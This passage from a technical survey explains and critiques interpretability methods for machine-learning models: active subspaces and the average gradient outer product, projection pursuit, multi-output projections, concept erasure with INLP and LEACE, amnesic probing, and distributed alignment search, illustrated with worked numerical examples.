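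In one example, the network mistook a picket fence for a space heater with 90% confidence. The four nearest neighbours by contribution were all space heaters, but the neighbours by raw activation included two picket fences, which could have alerted a user to the error. The paper therefore recommends using both searches.

### Limits that the paper acknowledges

Caicedo and colleagues note that the method needs calibration data, a linear final layer and a meaningful baseline. They argue that calibration is needed only once, that standard networks have a linear final layer, and that users can choose another baseline if zero makes no sense for their data.

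Interactions are harder to handle. Adult's 124 columns form 7,626 pairs, each of which needs further runs and projections, so the paper suggests examining only selected pairs. Pena-Campos and colleagues propose using the size of the residual to measure all interactions together directly, but Caicedo and colleagues found such diagnostics difficult to interpret in preliminary experiments. A possible reason is that the two networks both compute $x_1x_2$, but the residual holds 5% of the output's variance in one and all of it in the other.

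The curves are also less meaningful for poorly trained networks. Caicedo and colleagues call this correct behaviour, because the method reads out whatever the network has learned. But a badly trained network still computes a function, and an explanation should recover it. Comparing the curves with the network's own outputs would show whether the problem comes from the network or the method, which a comparison with the true function cannot do.

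The paper presents the separation of evidence for and against a class as NObSP-CAM's distinctive contribution, but its heat maps and their evaluation use only the positive evidence. It leaves the study of negative evidence to future work.

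## Projecting the inputs onto a few directions

Describing a model one input at a time works badly when the inputs matter only in combination. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal inputs, half of the variance of $f = (x_1+x_2)^2$ is interaction, yet the output depends on a single number, the sum of the inputs. An analyst can look for such combinations directly by approximating the model as

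$$f(x) \approx g(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with few rows. Each row turns the inputs into one weighted sum, and $g$ can be any function of these sums. With a single row, $g(Wx)$ is a ridge function.

Choosing a subset of the inputs is the special case in which each row of $W$ picks out one input. This does poorly on $(x_1+x_2)^2$, where the best function of $x_1$ alone, $x_1^2+1$, accounts for 25% of the variance, while a function of $x_1+x_2$ accounts for all of it.

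### Active subspaces

A smooth model has exactly the form $g(Wx)$ if its gradient always lies in the span of the rows of $W$, an equivalence that Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) recall in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. Gradients can therefore reveal $W$. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, developed this idea for engineering simulations with hundreds of parameters. They average the outer product of the gradient with itself and compute the eigenvectors:

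$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(X)\,\nabla f(X)^\top\big] = \sum_k \lambda_k\, w_k w_k^\top, \qquad \lambda_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(w_k^\top \nabla f(X))^2\big].$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the model's mean squared slope along the direction $w_k$. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues become the rows of $W$, and their span is the active subspace. For this $W$, the best $g$ is the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f \mid Wx]$, which is the orthogonal projection of $f$ onto functions of $Wx$.

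For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ the gradient is $2(x_1+x_2)\,(1,1)$. Since $x_1+x_2$ has variance 2,

$$C = 4 \times 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}8&8\\8&8\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 16 and 0. The first eigenvector is proportional to $(1,1)$, so one direction suffices.

Constantine and colleagues give the example $\exp(0.7x_1+0.3x_2)$, with both inputs uniform between $-1$ and $1$. The gradient at any point gives the direction $(0.7, 0.3)$. They compare this with Sobol indices of 0.1915 and 0.0361 for the two inputs, but these numbers are variances. Divided by the output's total variance, they are 82% and 15%, with 2% left for the interaction. These shares rank the inputs correctly but don't show that the function varies along only one direction.

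### The error bound and its assumptions

Keeping $n$ of $m$ directions gives an approximation $F$ whose error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(f-F)^2 \leq c\,(\lambda_{n+1} + \dots + \lambda_m).$$

The constant $c$ comes from a Poincaré inequality, which limits a function's variance to a multiple of its mean squared slope. For independent standard normal inputs, $c = 1$. If the model is $(x_1+x_2)^2 + 0.1(x_1-x_2)$, the second eigenvalue is 0.02, which equals the mean squared error from dropping the second eigenvector's direction.

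The theorem requires a model without jumps, with finite variance and finite average squared slopes. Its proof also applies the Poincaré inequality within each slice of the data on which $Wx$ is constant, so the inequality must hold with the same $c$ on every slice. Gaps in the data can make that impossible. Suppose the data form two separate clusters of equal size, and a classifier returns 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other. The gradient is zero at every data point, so every eigenvalue is zero, but the output's variance is 0.25. Decision trees have a similar problem, because their outputs change only in jumps.

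Even when the bound holds, the leading direction needn't be the most useful one. For example, let $f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$ with independent standard normal inputs. The sine term is small but steep, so the eigenvalue for $x_2$ is 12.5 and that for $x_1$ is 1. Keeping only the leading direction means keeping $x_2$, which accounts for 0.5% of the variance, and leaves an error of 1, which the bound allows.

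In practice analysts estimate $C$ from a sample of gradients, which tilts the directions slightly. Constantine and colleagues show that a tilt of size $\varepsilon$ adds a term proportional to the eigenvalues that were kept:

$$\mathbb{E}(f-F_\varepsilon)^2 \leq c\,\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n} + \sqrt{\lambda_{n+1}+\dots+\lambda_m}\Big)^2 .$$

For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a tilt of about six degrees, the bound is 0.16, which is 2% of the output's variance and very close to the true error.

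### Reading a mixture of inputs

If a simulation has 100 inputs but only one active direction $w$, an engineer can plot the output against $w^\top x$ and see the entire model, including every bend and threshold, in one curve.

The horizontal axis may have no meaning. A bank can tell an applicant that a high debt counted against them, but "0.7 times your standardised debt minus 0.3 times your standardised age" is not something the applicant can recognise or change. The directions also depend on the units of the inputs. For $x_1^2+x_2^2$ the two eigenvalues are equal, so the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary. Measuring $x_1$ in units a hundred times smaller makes its values a hundred times larger and divides its eigenvalue by 10,000, so $x_2$ appears to matter far more.

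To get a score for each input, one can read the diagonal of $C$, which holds the mean squared slope for that input. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets these entries as importance and the off-diagonal ones as the similarity between the gradients for two inputs. The diagonal alone discards the mixtures, as three models of independent standard normal inputs illustrate:

| Model | Diagonal of $C$ | Off-diagonal entry | Eigenvalues |
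|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)^2$ | 8, 8 | 8 | 16, 0 |
| $(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 8, 8 | −8 | 16, 0 |
| $\sqrt2\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | 8, 8 | 0 | 8, 8 |

For images, the diagonal of the matrix may be all that fits in memory. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the diagonal takes about 600 kilobytes and the full matrix about 90 gigabytes. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses the diagonal, averaged over the training images, to weight the gradient for a single image. This suppresses isolated spikes in the gradient, but it would also suppress a pixel that matters in that image and few others.

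In the correlated-inputs example, the gradient of $f = x_1$ is $(1, 0)$ everywhere, so $x_2$, which the model ignores, gets zero weight. Constantine and colleagues' recipe for normal inputs assumes that they are uncorrelated, so an analyst may first transform the inputs to make them so. With the symmetric version of that transformation, the leading direction becomes $(0.89, 0.45)$. The 0.45 is the weight of the second new variable, which mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$, so reading it as the weight of $x_2$ would wrongly attribute influence to that input. Converting the direction back to the original inputs gives $x_1$ alone.

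### The gradient matrix and what networks learn

Machine-learning researchers call the sample version of $C$ the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training builds this matrix into a network's weights. If $W_1$ now stands for the weights of the first layer, their hypothesis, the neural feature ansatz, is that

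$$W_1^\top W_1 \propto (\mathrm{AGOP})^\alpha$$

for some power $\alpha > 0$. The left side records which input directions the first layer amplifies. The right side needs only the model's gradients. (The ansatz makes the same claim about deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input.)

They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks on celebrity photographs, it was at least 0.97 in the first layer.

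The AGOP also exposed a shortcut in a network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy. The network's gradients were largest around the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with one person's, accuracy fell by 3.7 points, but replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.2 points. Because the test changes the eyes and reruns the network, it shows that the network uses them, which a correlation between lipstick and eye make-up could not show. The two replaced regions may differ in size, though, so the drops do not precisely measure their relative importance.

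If the AGOP identifies useful directions, other models can use it. A kernel machine predicts from similarities between cases and normally treats all input directions alike. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' recursive feature machine fits a kernel machine, computes its AGOP, rescales the inputs with a power of that matrix and fits again. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the benchmark on 120 tabular datasets. Average accuracy was 85.1% with the AGOP and 83.7% for the same kernel without it, a modest gain.

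### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues prove that the ansatz holds for networks made only of linear layers, under idealised training and with suitable starting weights. The power is $1/L$ for $L$ layers, so no single $\alpha$ fits every depth. They also give a counterexample with a nonlinear network. The function $\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$ has a two-unit network whose $W_1^\top W_1$ is the identity matrix. When all four combinations of signs are equally likely,

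$$\mathrm{AGOP} \to \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity.

The failure looks small by the usual measure, the cosine similarity between the two matrices, which is still 0.97 when $\alpha = 1/2$. But a high value is weak evidence that training created the match, because in one of Tansley and colleagues' experiments with a linear network the similarity was already 0.915 before training.

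Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the ansatz with a relation that must hold whenever training with weight decay, a penalty $\lambda$ on squared weights, has settled. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero and multiplying by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\operatorname{mean}_i\big(s_i a_i^\top\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the layer's input for case $i$, $s_i$ is the gradient of that case's loss with respect to $a_i$, and the mean runs over the training cases. On two image datasets this matrix generally matched the trained weights better than the AGOP did. They also constructed training problems in which the AGOP was nearly uncorrelated with the weights. In the recursive feature machine, however, their matrix gave 85.2% accuracy, practically the same as the AGOP.

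These failures concern the theory of training more than explanation, since the AGOP describes a model's average slopes whether or not they match the weights. It does not describe how the network computes its output. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that networks with different hidden representations have the same AGOP if they compute the same function. NObSP's curves, by contrast, can differ between two such networks.

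*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the AGOP of a fitted model can find the directions that matter in the data after a single kernel fit, when the true function depends on a few linear combinations of the inputs. But *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that in another case the true directions' share of the sum of the AGOP's eigenvalues shrinks to zero, even when the AGOP is averaged over unlimited fresh data.

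The two results need not conflict. Suppose that among 1,000 directions the true one has an eigenvalue of 10 and each of the others 0.1. The true direction's eigenvalue is 100 times any other, yet it is only 9% of the total, and reaching 90% would take about 890 directions. In such a case, a gap after the first few eigenvalues is a better guide to how many directions to keep than their share of the total.

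### Projection pursuit

Statisticians were looking for informative directions long before active subspaces. Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle (1981) introduced projection pursuit regression, which fits a sum of ridge functions,

$$f(x) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^r g_j(w_j^\top x).$$

The algorithm starts from a trial direction, smooths the outcomes against the projected inputs to get a curve, and adjusts the direction to reduce the squared error. It alternates between these two steps until the fit stops improving, then fits the next term to the residuals. To explain an existing model, one fits the sum to the model's predictions instead of the outcomes. The algorithm never uses the model's gradient, so it also works for tree ensembles.

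In *Scalable black-box model explainability through low-dimensional visualizations*, Sinha (2017) proposed using projection pursuit to explain individual predictions through interactive displays. In a sum of ridge functions, the case to be explained has one position on each curve, and the heights of the curves there add up to the approximate prediction. An analyst who cares only about similar cases can give them more weight in the fit, as LIME does.

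For $f = x_1x_2$, two curves based on the squares of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, as in the NObSP example, reproduce the model exactly. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ they contribute 2.25 and −0.25. But the directions are not unique, because for any $c \neq 0$

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+cx_2)^2 - (x_1-cx_2)^2}{4c} .$$

With $c = 3$ the contributions are 4.08 and −2.08. Both explanations are exact, so the analyst can't use goodness of fit to choose which mixtures to report.

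### Models with several outputs

For a model with several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of the matrices for the individual outputs, as in the definition that *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) uses. Mević, Szedmak and Krivić (2026), in *eXProj*, take a different approach and project each input onto the outputs. Let $x$ be the list of one input's values over all cases, and let the columns of $\hat Y$ hold the predictions for each output. Their 2025 paper on an earlier version, *Projective Operator-based Explanations for Multi-Output Prediction Models in Semiconductor Industry*, gives the formulas

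$$Px = \hat Y(\hat Y^\top \hat Y)^{-1}\hat Y^\top x, \qquad \rho = \frac{x^\top Px}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert Px\rVert} .$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is the global explanation, and its product with the input's standardised value is the local explanation. Since $P$ is an orthogonal projector, $\rho$ equals $\lVert Px\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$, which is 1 if the outputs determine the input linearly and 0 if they are uncorrelated with it. The published charts show negative values, but $\rho$ as defined can't be negative, so the sign must come from a step that the formula omits. If an input raises one output and lowers another, $\rho$ has no natural sign.

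With the single output $f = x_1$, $\rho$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$, which the model does not use. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the local scores are 1 and 1.6, so $x_2$ gets the larger score. The full method first selects at most as many inputs as there are outputs, correcting each time for those already chosen, and would drop $x_2$ here. It can still select an unused input. Suppose a model has outputs $x_1+x_3$ and $x_4$, where $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent, and an unused input $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1+x_3$. The method selects $x_4$ and then $x_2$, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ each have a correlation of only 0.71 with their sum.

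The coefficient also does not reflect the size of an effect. If one output is $1000x_1$ and the other $0.001x_2$, with independent inputs, both inputs have $\rho = 1$. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that an attribution satisfying the classical Shapley axioms has to treat each output separately, so a joint score must violate at least one axiom. In the example with $f = x_1$, the raw scores violate two, since an input that $f$ does not use gets credit and the scores add up to 2.6 instead of 1.

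In one example from an air-quality model with 26 outputs, ozone at one location two days earlier was high and received a strongly negative score, which Mević and colleagues interpret as opposing the dominant direction of the outputs. Yet the model predicted that ozone at the same location would be 1.24 standard deviations above average. We can't tell from the score whether the earlier ozone raised or lowered that prediction.

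### Experiments and a user study

Mević and colleagues report that eXProj is competitive in stability and much faster than SHAP and LIME on five datasets. Detailed figures are available for the earlier version, ProjEx, whose main application is a factory process that deposits metal films on silicon wafers. The data cover 3,598 production runs, with 104 process parameters and 19 outputs. On 720 test runs, the first five parameters selected using the measured outputs and the first five selected using a decision tree's predictions had only one in common. To explain the model, the method therefore has to use the model's predictions rather than the measured outputs.

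Mević (2025), in *Explainable Virtual Metrology in Semiconductor Industry*, compared ProjEx with four other methods on a sales dataset with 12 outputs. The stability index measures how consistently a method selects the same inputs across five subsets of the data, and the stability correlation also takes their order into account:

| Method | Stability index | Stability correlation | Time (seconds) |
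|---|---|---|---|
| ProjEx | 0.81 | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.91 | 0.67 | 609 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1,268 |
| SHAP | 0.91 | 0.80 | 12 |
| TreeInterpreter | 0.92 | 0.80 | 16 |

ProjEx was the fastest and the least stable. On the wafer data, however, it had the highest stability index, 0.96 compared with 0.88 for SHAP, but the index appears to count differences between the explanations of different outputs as instability. This would favour ProjEx, which gives one explanation for all outputs, over a method that correctly finds different causes for different outputs.

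ProjEx also produced the simplest explanations in Mević's tests. On the sales data, its effective complexity (roughly the number of inputs with a non-negligible score) was 4.75, compared with 5.59 for KernelSHAP and 400 for LIME. Part of this advantage arises because ProjEx can select at most 12 inputs on that data.

In the user study, 80 volunteers aged 18 to 36 rated their satisfaction with ProjEx explanations on a five-point scale. The mean was 3.25 and the most common answer was 3. The 57 participants with experience of AI gave almost the same mean, 3.27. The volunteers rated no other method. Satisfaction also doesn't measure whether an engineer could use an explanation to find a fault in the process.

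## Projecting a network's internal activations

NObSP projects a network's predictions over a whole sample, and active subspaces project its inputs. An analyst can also project a layer's activation vector $h$ for a single case, then run the remaining layers on the result. An orthogonal projector $P$ splits the vector into a part inside a chosen subspace and a part outside it:

$$h = Ph + (I - P)h .$$

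The analyst can remove the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, keep only that part, or replace it with the corresponding part from another input. The analyst then attributes the resulting change in the output to the subspace.

Suppose a layer has activations $h = (3, 1)$ and the rest of the network computes $2h_1 + h_2$, which is 7. If the subspace is the line through the origin and $(1, 1)$, the part of $h$ inside it is $(2, 2)$ and the part outside is $(1, -1)$. Removing the inside part lowers the output to 1, and keeping only the inside part gives 6. If another case has activations $(1, 5)$, its inside part is $(3, 3)$. Replacing the $(2, 2)$ in $h$ with $(3, 3)$ gives $(4, 2)$ and an output of 10.

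The outputs for the two parts add up to 7 because the later computation is linear. If that computation were $h_1^2$, the parts would give 4 and 1, but the whole would give 9. An analyst who removes the inside part would credit it with 8, and one who keeps only that part would credit it with 4.

Researchers mostly use these operations to find out whether a network relies on some property of its input, such as a word's grammatical category. To do this they need a subspace that corresponds to the property.

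### Erasing a property by repeated projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes the directions that allow a linear classifier to predict a property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier with weights $W$ on the vectors, then project every vector orthogonally onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors $x$ with $Wx = 0$. That classifier can no longer predict the property, but a new one trained on the projected vectors may do so using another direction. They repeat both steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

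One test of INLP used GloVe vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. Before INLP was applied, a linear classifier could tell words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so the vectors retained much of the gender information in non-linear form.

INLP can also remove too much. Suppose the vector is $(x_1, x_2)$, where the two components have correlation 0.8, and the property to erase is $x_1$. The first round deletes $x_1$ and leaves $(0, x_2)$, which still predicts 64% of the variance of $x_1$. The second round therefore deletes $x_2$ as well, including the part that was uncorrelated with $x_1$, and leaves only the zero vector.

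In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender with a single projection based on the difference between the groups' means. This prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the other relations between words less. But INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations.

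### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why a single projection is enough. It proves that no linear predictor of a class label can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes share a mean, always guessing the predictor's output at that mean therefore does at least as well as the predictor itself.

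Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the class labels. An eraser therefore only has to send the columns of the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero, which takes at most $k - 1$ directions for $k$ classes. Among all linear maps (with a constant shift) that do this, LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, changes the vectors least on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]) .$$

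$W$ is now a whitening matrix, which makes the activations uncorrelated with equal variance, and $W^+$ reverses the whitening. Between these two steps, $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ projects the whitened activations orthogonally onto the directions that correlate with the property. The formula subtracts the result from $x$.

LEACE also works for a numerical property, although the guarantee then covers only least-squares prediction. If $c$ lists the covariances of the activations with the property and $\Sigma$ is the activations' own covariance matrix, the formula for mean-zero activations becomes

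$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c .$$

In the two-coordinate case $c = (1, 0.8)$ and $\Sigma^{-1}c = (1, 0)$, so LEACE subtracts $x_1(1, 0.8)$ and leaves $(0,\ x_2 - 0.8x_1)$.

| Operation | What remains | Correlation of the remainder with $x_1$ | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first coordinate | $(0,\ x_2)$ | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | none | 2.00 |
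| Orthogonal projection that removes $(1, 0.8)$ | $(-0.49,\ 0.61)\,(x_2 - 0.8x_1)$ | 0 | 1.78 |
| LEACE | $(0,\ x_2 - 0.8x_1)$ | 0 | 1.64 |

The LEACE matrix in this case, with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 1)$, is an oblique projector. Erasure determines only what must be mapped to zero, so LEACE can project onto a subspace that reduces the total change.

A linear score can reveal a property even when the groups that differ in it have equal means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the score can still rank the groups differently. For example, suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while 90% of the other group score 1 and 10% score $-9$. Both means are zero, yet a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first 90% of the time.

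Means can also be equal over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from vectors that BERT, a language model, had computed for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy in predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct recognition fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that vectors for men and women in the same profession, such as nursing, still had different means.

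### Erased information and used information

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the correlated-inputs example are a layer's activations, erasure gives credit to $x_2$ even though the output doesn't depend on it. To erase $x_2$, LEACE replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. For the observation $(1, 2)$, this lowers the output from 1 to $-0.6$, so $x_2$ appears to contribute 1.6. Deleting only the second coordinate leaves the output at 1 and gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0.

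LEACE can guarantee that a later linear layer has no linear access to a property, but a resulting change in the output does not prove that the network was using that property rather than a correlated one.

### Removing grammar from a language model

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words. Earlier studies had relied on probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Amnesic probing removes the property from the activations and measures how much worse the model predicts words.

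They included two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large deletion might harm the model. If this does as much damage, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property. The second restores the true property labels and retrains the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

These are the results for BERT's last layer when the input includes the word to be predicted. Without intervention, accuracy was 94%.

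| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named-entity type | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
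| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could easily detect phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not harm the model's predictions, so the final prediction step apparently does not depend on it. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing information at random. In the version of the experiment where BERT had to guess a hidden word, the harm was mostly to function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

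Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but the evidence for this is weak. Erasing the labels removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and random removal did nearly as much damage. In the hidden-word version, the procedure removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the space contains, and both types of removal gave an accuracy of 4.67%.

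The control that restores labels cannot detect the problem with correlated properties either. In the correlated-inputs example, LEACE leaves $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. A retrained final step that is given $x_2$ again can reconstruct $x_1$ perfectly, so the control would seem to confirm that the network had used $x_2$.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment one layer at a time for 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP, whereas it stayed mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect of part of speech at layer 11 using INLP, but they had subtracted the damage caused by random removal.

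Later layers can rebuild a property that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It fits each layer's eraser in order, from first to last, because each edit changes the activations in later layers.

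One study erased part-of-speech information from two families of language models and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier erasure method that uses an orthogonal projection.

| Model | No change | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Word-fragment frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
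| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

They interpret the increase as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. However, after scrubbing, Pythia 12B had a higher loss than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each word fragment (last column), so it had lost more than grammatical information. The later layers probably failed because they received activations unlike any from training. The random control does not rule this out, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change, and a random direction may carry little of the activations' variance.

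Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors. In the two-coordinate case, LEACE turns $(-1, 1)$, of length 1.41, into $(0, 1.8)$. In some models this growth compounded over the layers until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with SAL whenever the total variance would otherwise increase.

### Searching for a variable by swapping

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network implements, and looks for a subspace that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, test a subspace by running the network on a "base" input but replacing the part of the activation inside the subspace with the part from a "source" input:

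$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) .$$

The hypothesised algorithm predicts what the output should be if the variable took its value from the source. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $P$ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match these predictions as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output, and researchers compute it on pairs of inputs that were not used to fit $P$.

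One example in the DAS paper is a small network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Take the base $(0, 1)$ and the source $(1, 1)$. Replacing p in the base with p from the source should give "true". Swapping only the activation $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is "false". If DAS first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals p. Swapping that coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$, which is "true". The network represents p and q separately, but neither is represented by a single neuron.

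In a larger test, a network saw two pairs of objects and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no otherwise. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. The hypothesised variable was whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that this subspace split into separate representations of the two words, so the perfect score did not show that the layer had already computed the relation between them.

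The analyst must also choose the subspace's size. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate size and keeps the best. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, instead learn a mask that determines how many rotated coordinates to swap.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output in the intended way even if the network does not use the swapped subspace. A direction needs two properties for a swap along it to work. It must differ between the two inputs, and changes along it must be able to affect the output. A slanted direction can get these properties from two unrelated sources:

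$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\big) .$$

The disconnected direction varies with the feature but has no effect on the later layers. The dormant direction would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value for both inputs.

Suppose $h_1$ is 1 or $-1$ depending on some feature, $h_2$ is always 0, and the later layers return $h_2$, so the output is always 0. If the base is $(-1, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$, swapping along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives $(0, 1)$, which changes the output to 1. The swap turns a difference in $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$ that no real input produces. Swapping the entire activation, or $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone, would leave the output at 0.

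Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in the MLP layers of language models. The hidden activations of these layers affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that maps them to a smaller space, which leaves many directions disconnected. They tested this on indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes a sentence by choosing the correct one of two names. In one MLP layer, DAS found a direction that appeared to encode the names' positions, although a detailed earlier analysis had found that this layer played a negligible role. DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, and further experiments confirmed that the model used this direction.

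The argument also applies to methods that edit facts in language models by changing one layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of this kind. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain why such edits succeed even in layers that do not store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated DAS.

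A simple network shows why the definition is hard to apply. Let $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = -x$, and let the output be $h_1 + h_2$. The output is always zero, but each activation encodes $x$, and swapping either one alone changes the output. The $h_1$ direction is, up to scale, the sum of a disconnected direction, $(1, -1)$, and a dormant one, $(1, 1)$, even though it seems natural to say that $h_1$ carries $x$. The geometry is the same as in the first example, rotated by 45 degrees.

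Makelov and colleagues recognise this equivalence. They accept that a model could contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would contain such a pair. The disagreement is therefore partly about which directions count as the network's real variables, and swapping activations along one direction cannot settle that question. An analyst can also swap the entire layer. If that has no effect but swapping only the subspace has a large one, the claim that the subspace carries the feature needs other support.

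### Non-linear alignments

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form in which the analyst applies any learnable, invertible map to the activations, swaps coordinates, and maps back. This can reveal variables that a network stores along curves.

A sufficiently flexible map can also make success meaningless. Suppose a network answers "p and q" correctly and gives each of the four possible inputs a different activation vector. The map can send each vector to its own pair $(p, q)$ and back again, like a lookup table. Swapping p in the pair and mapping back then produces the vector for the input with the new p, so the network answers with 100% accuracy however the layer arranges its information.

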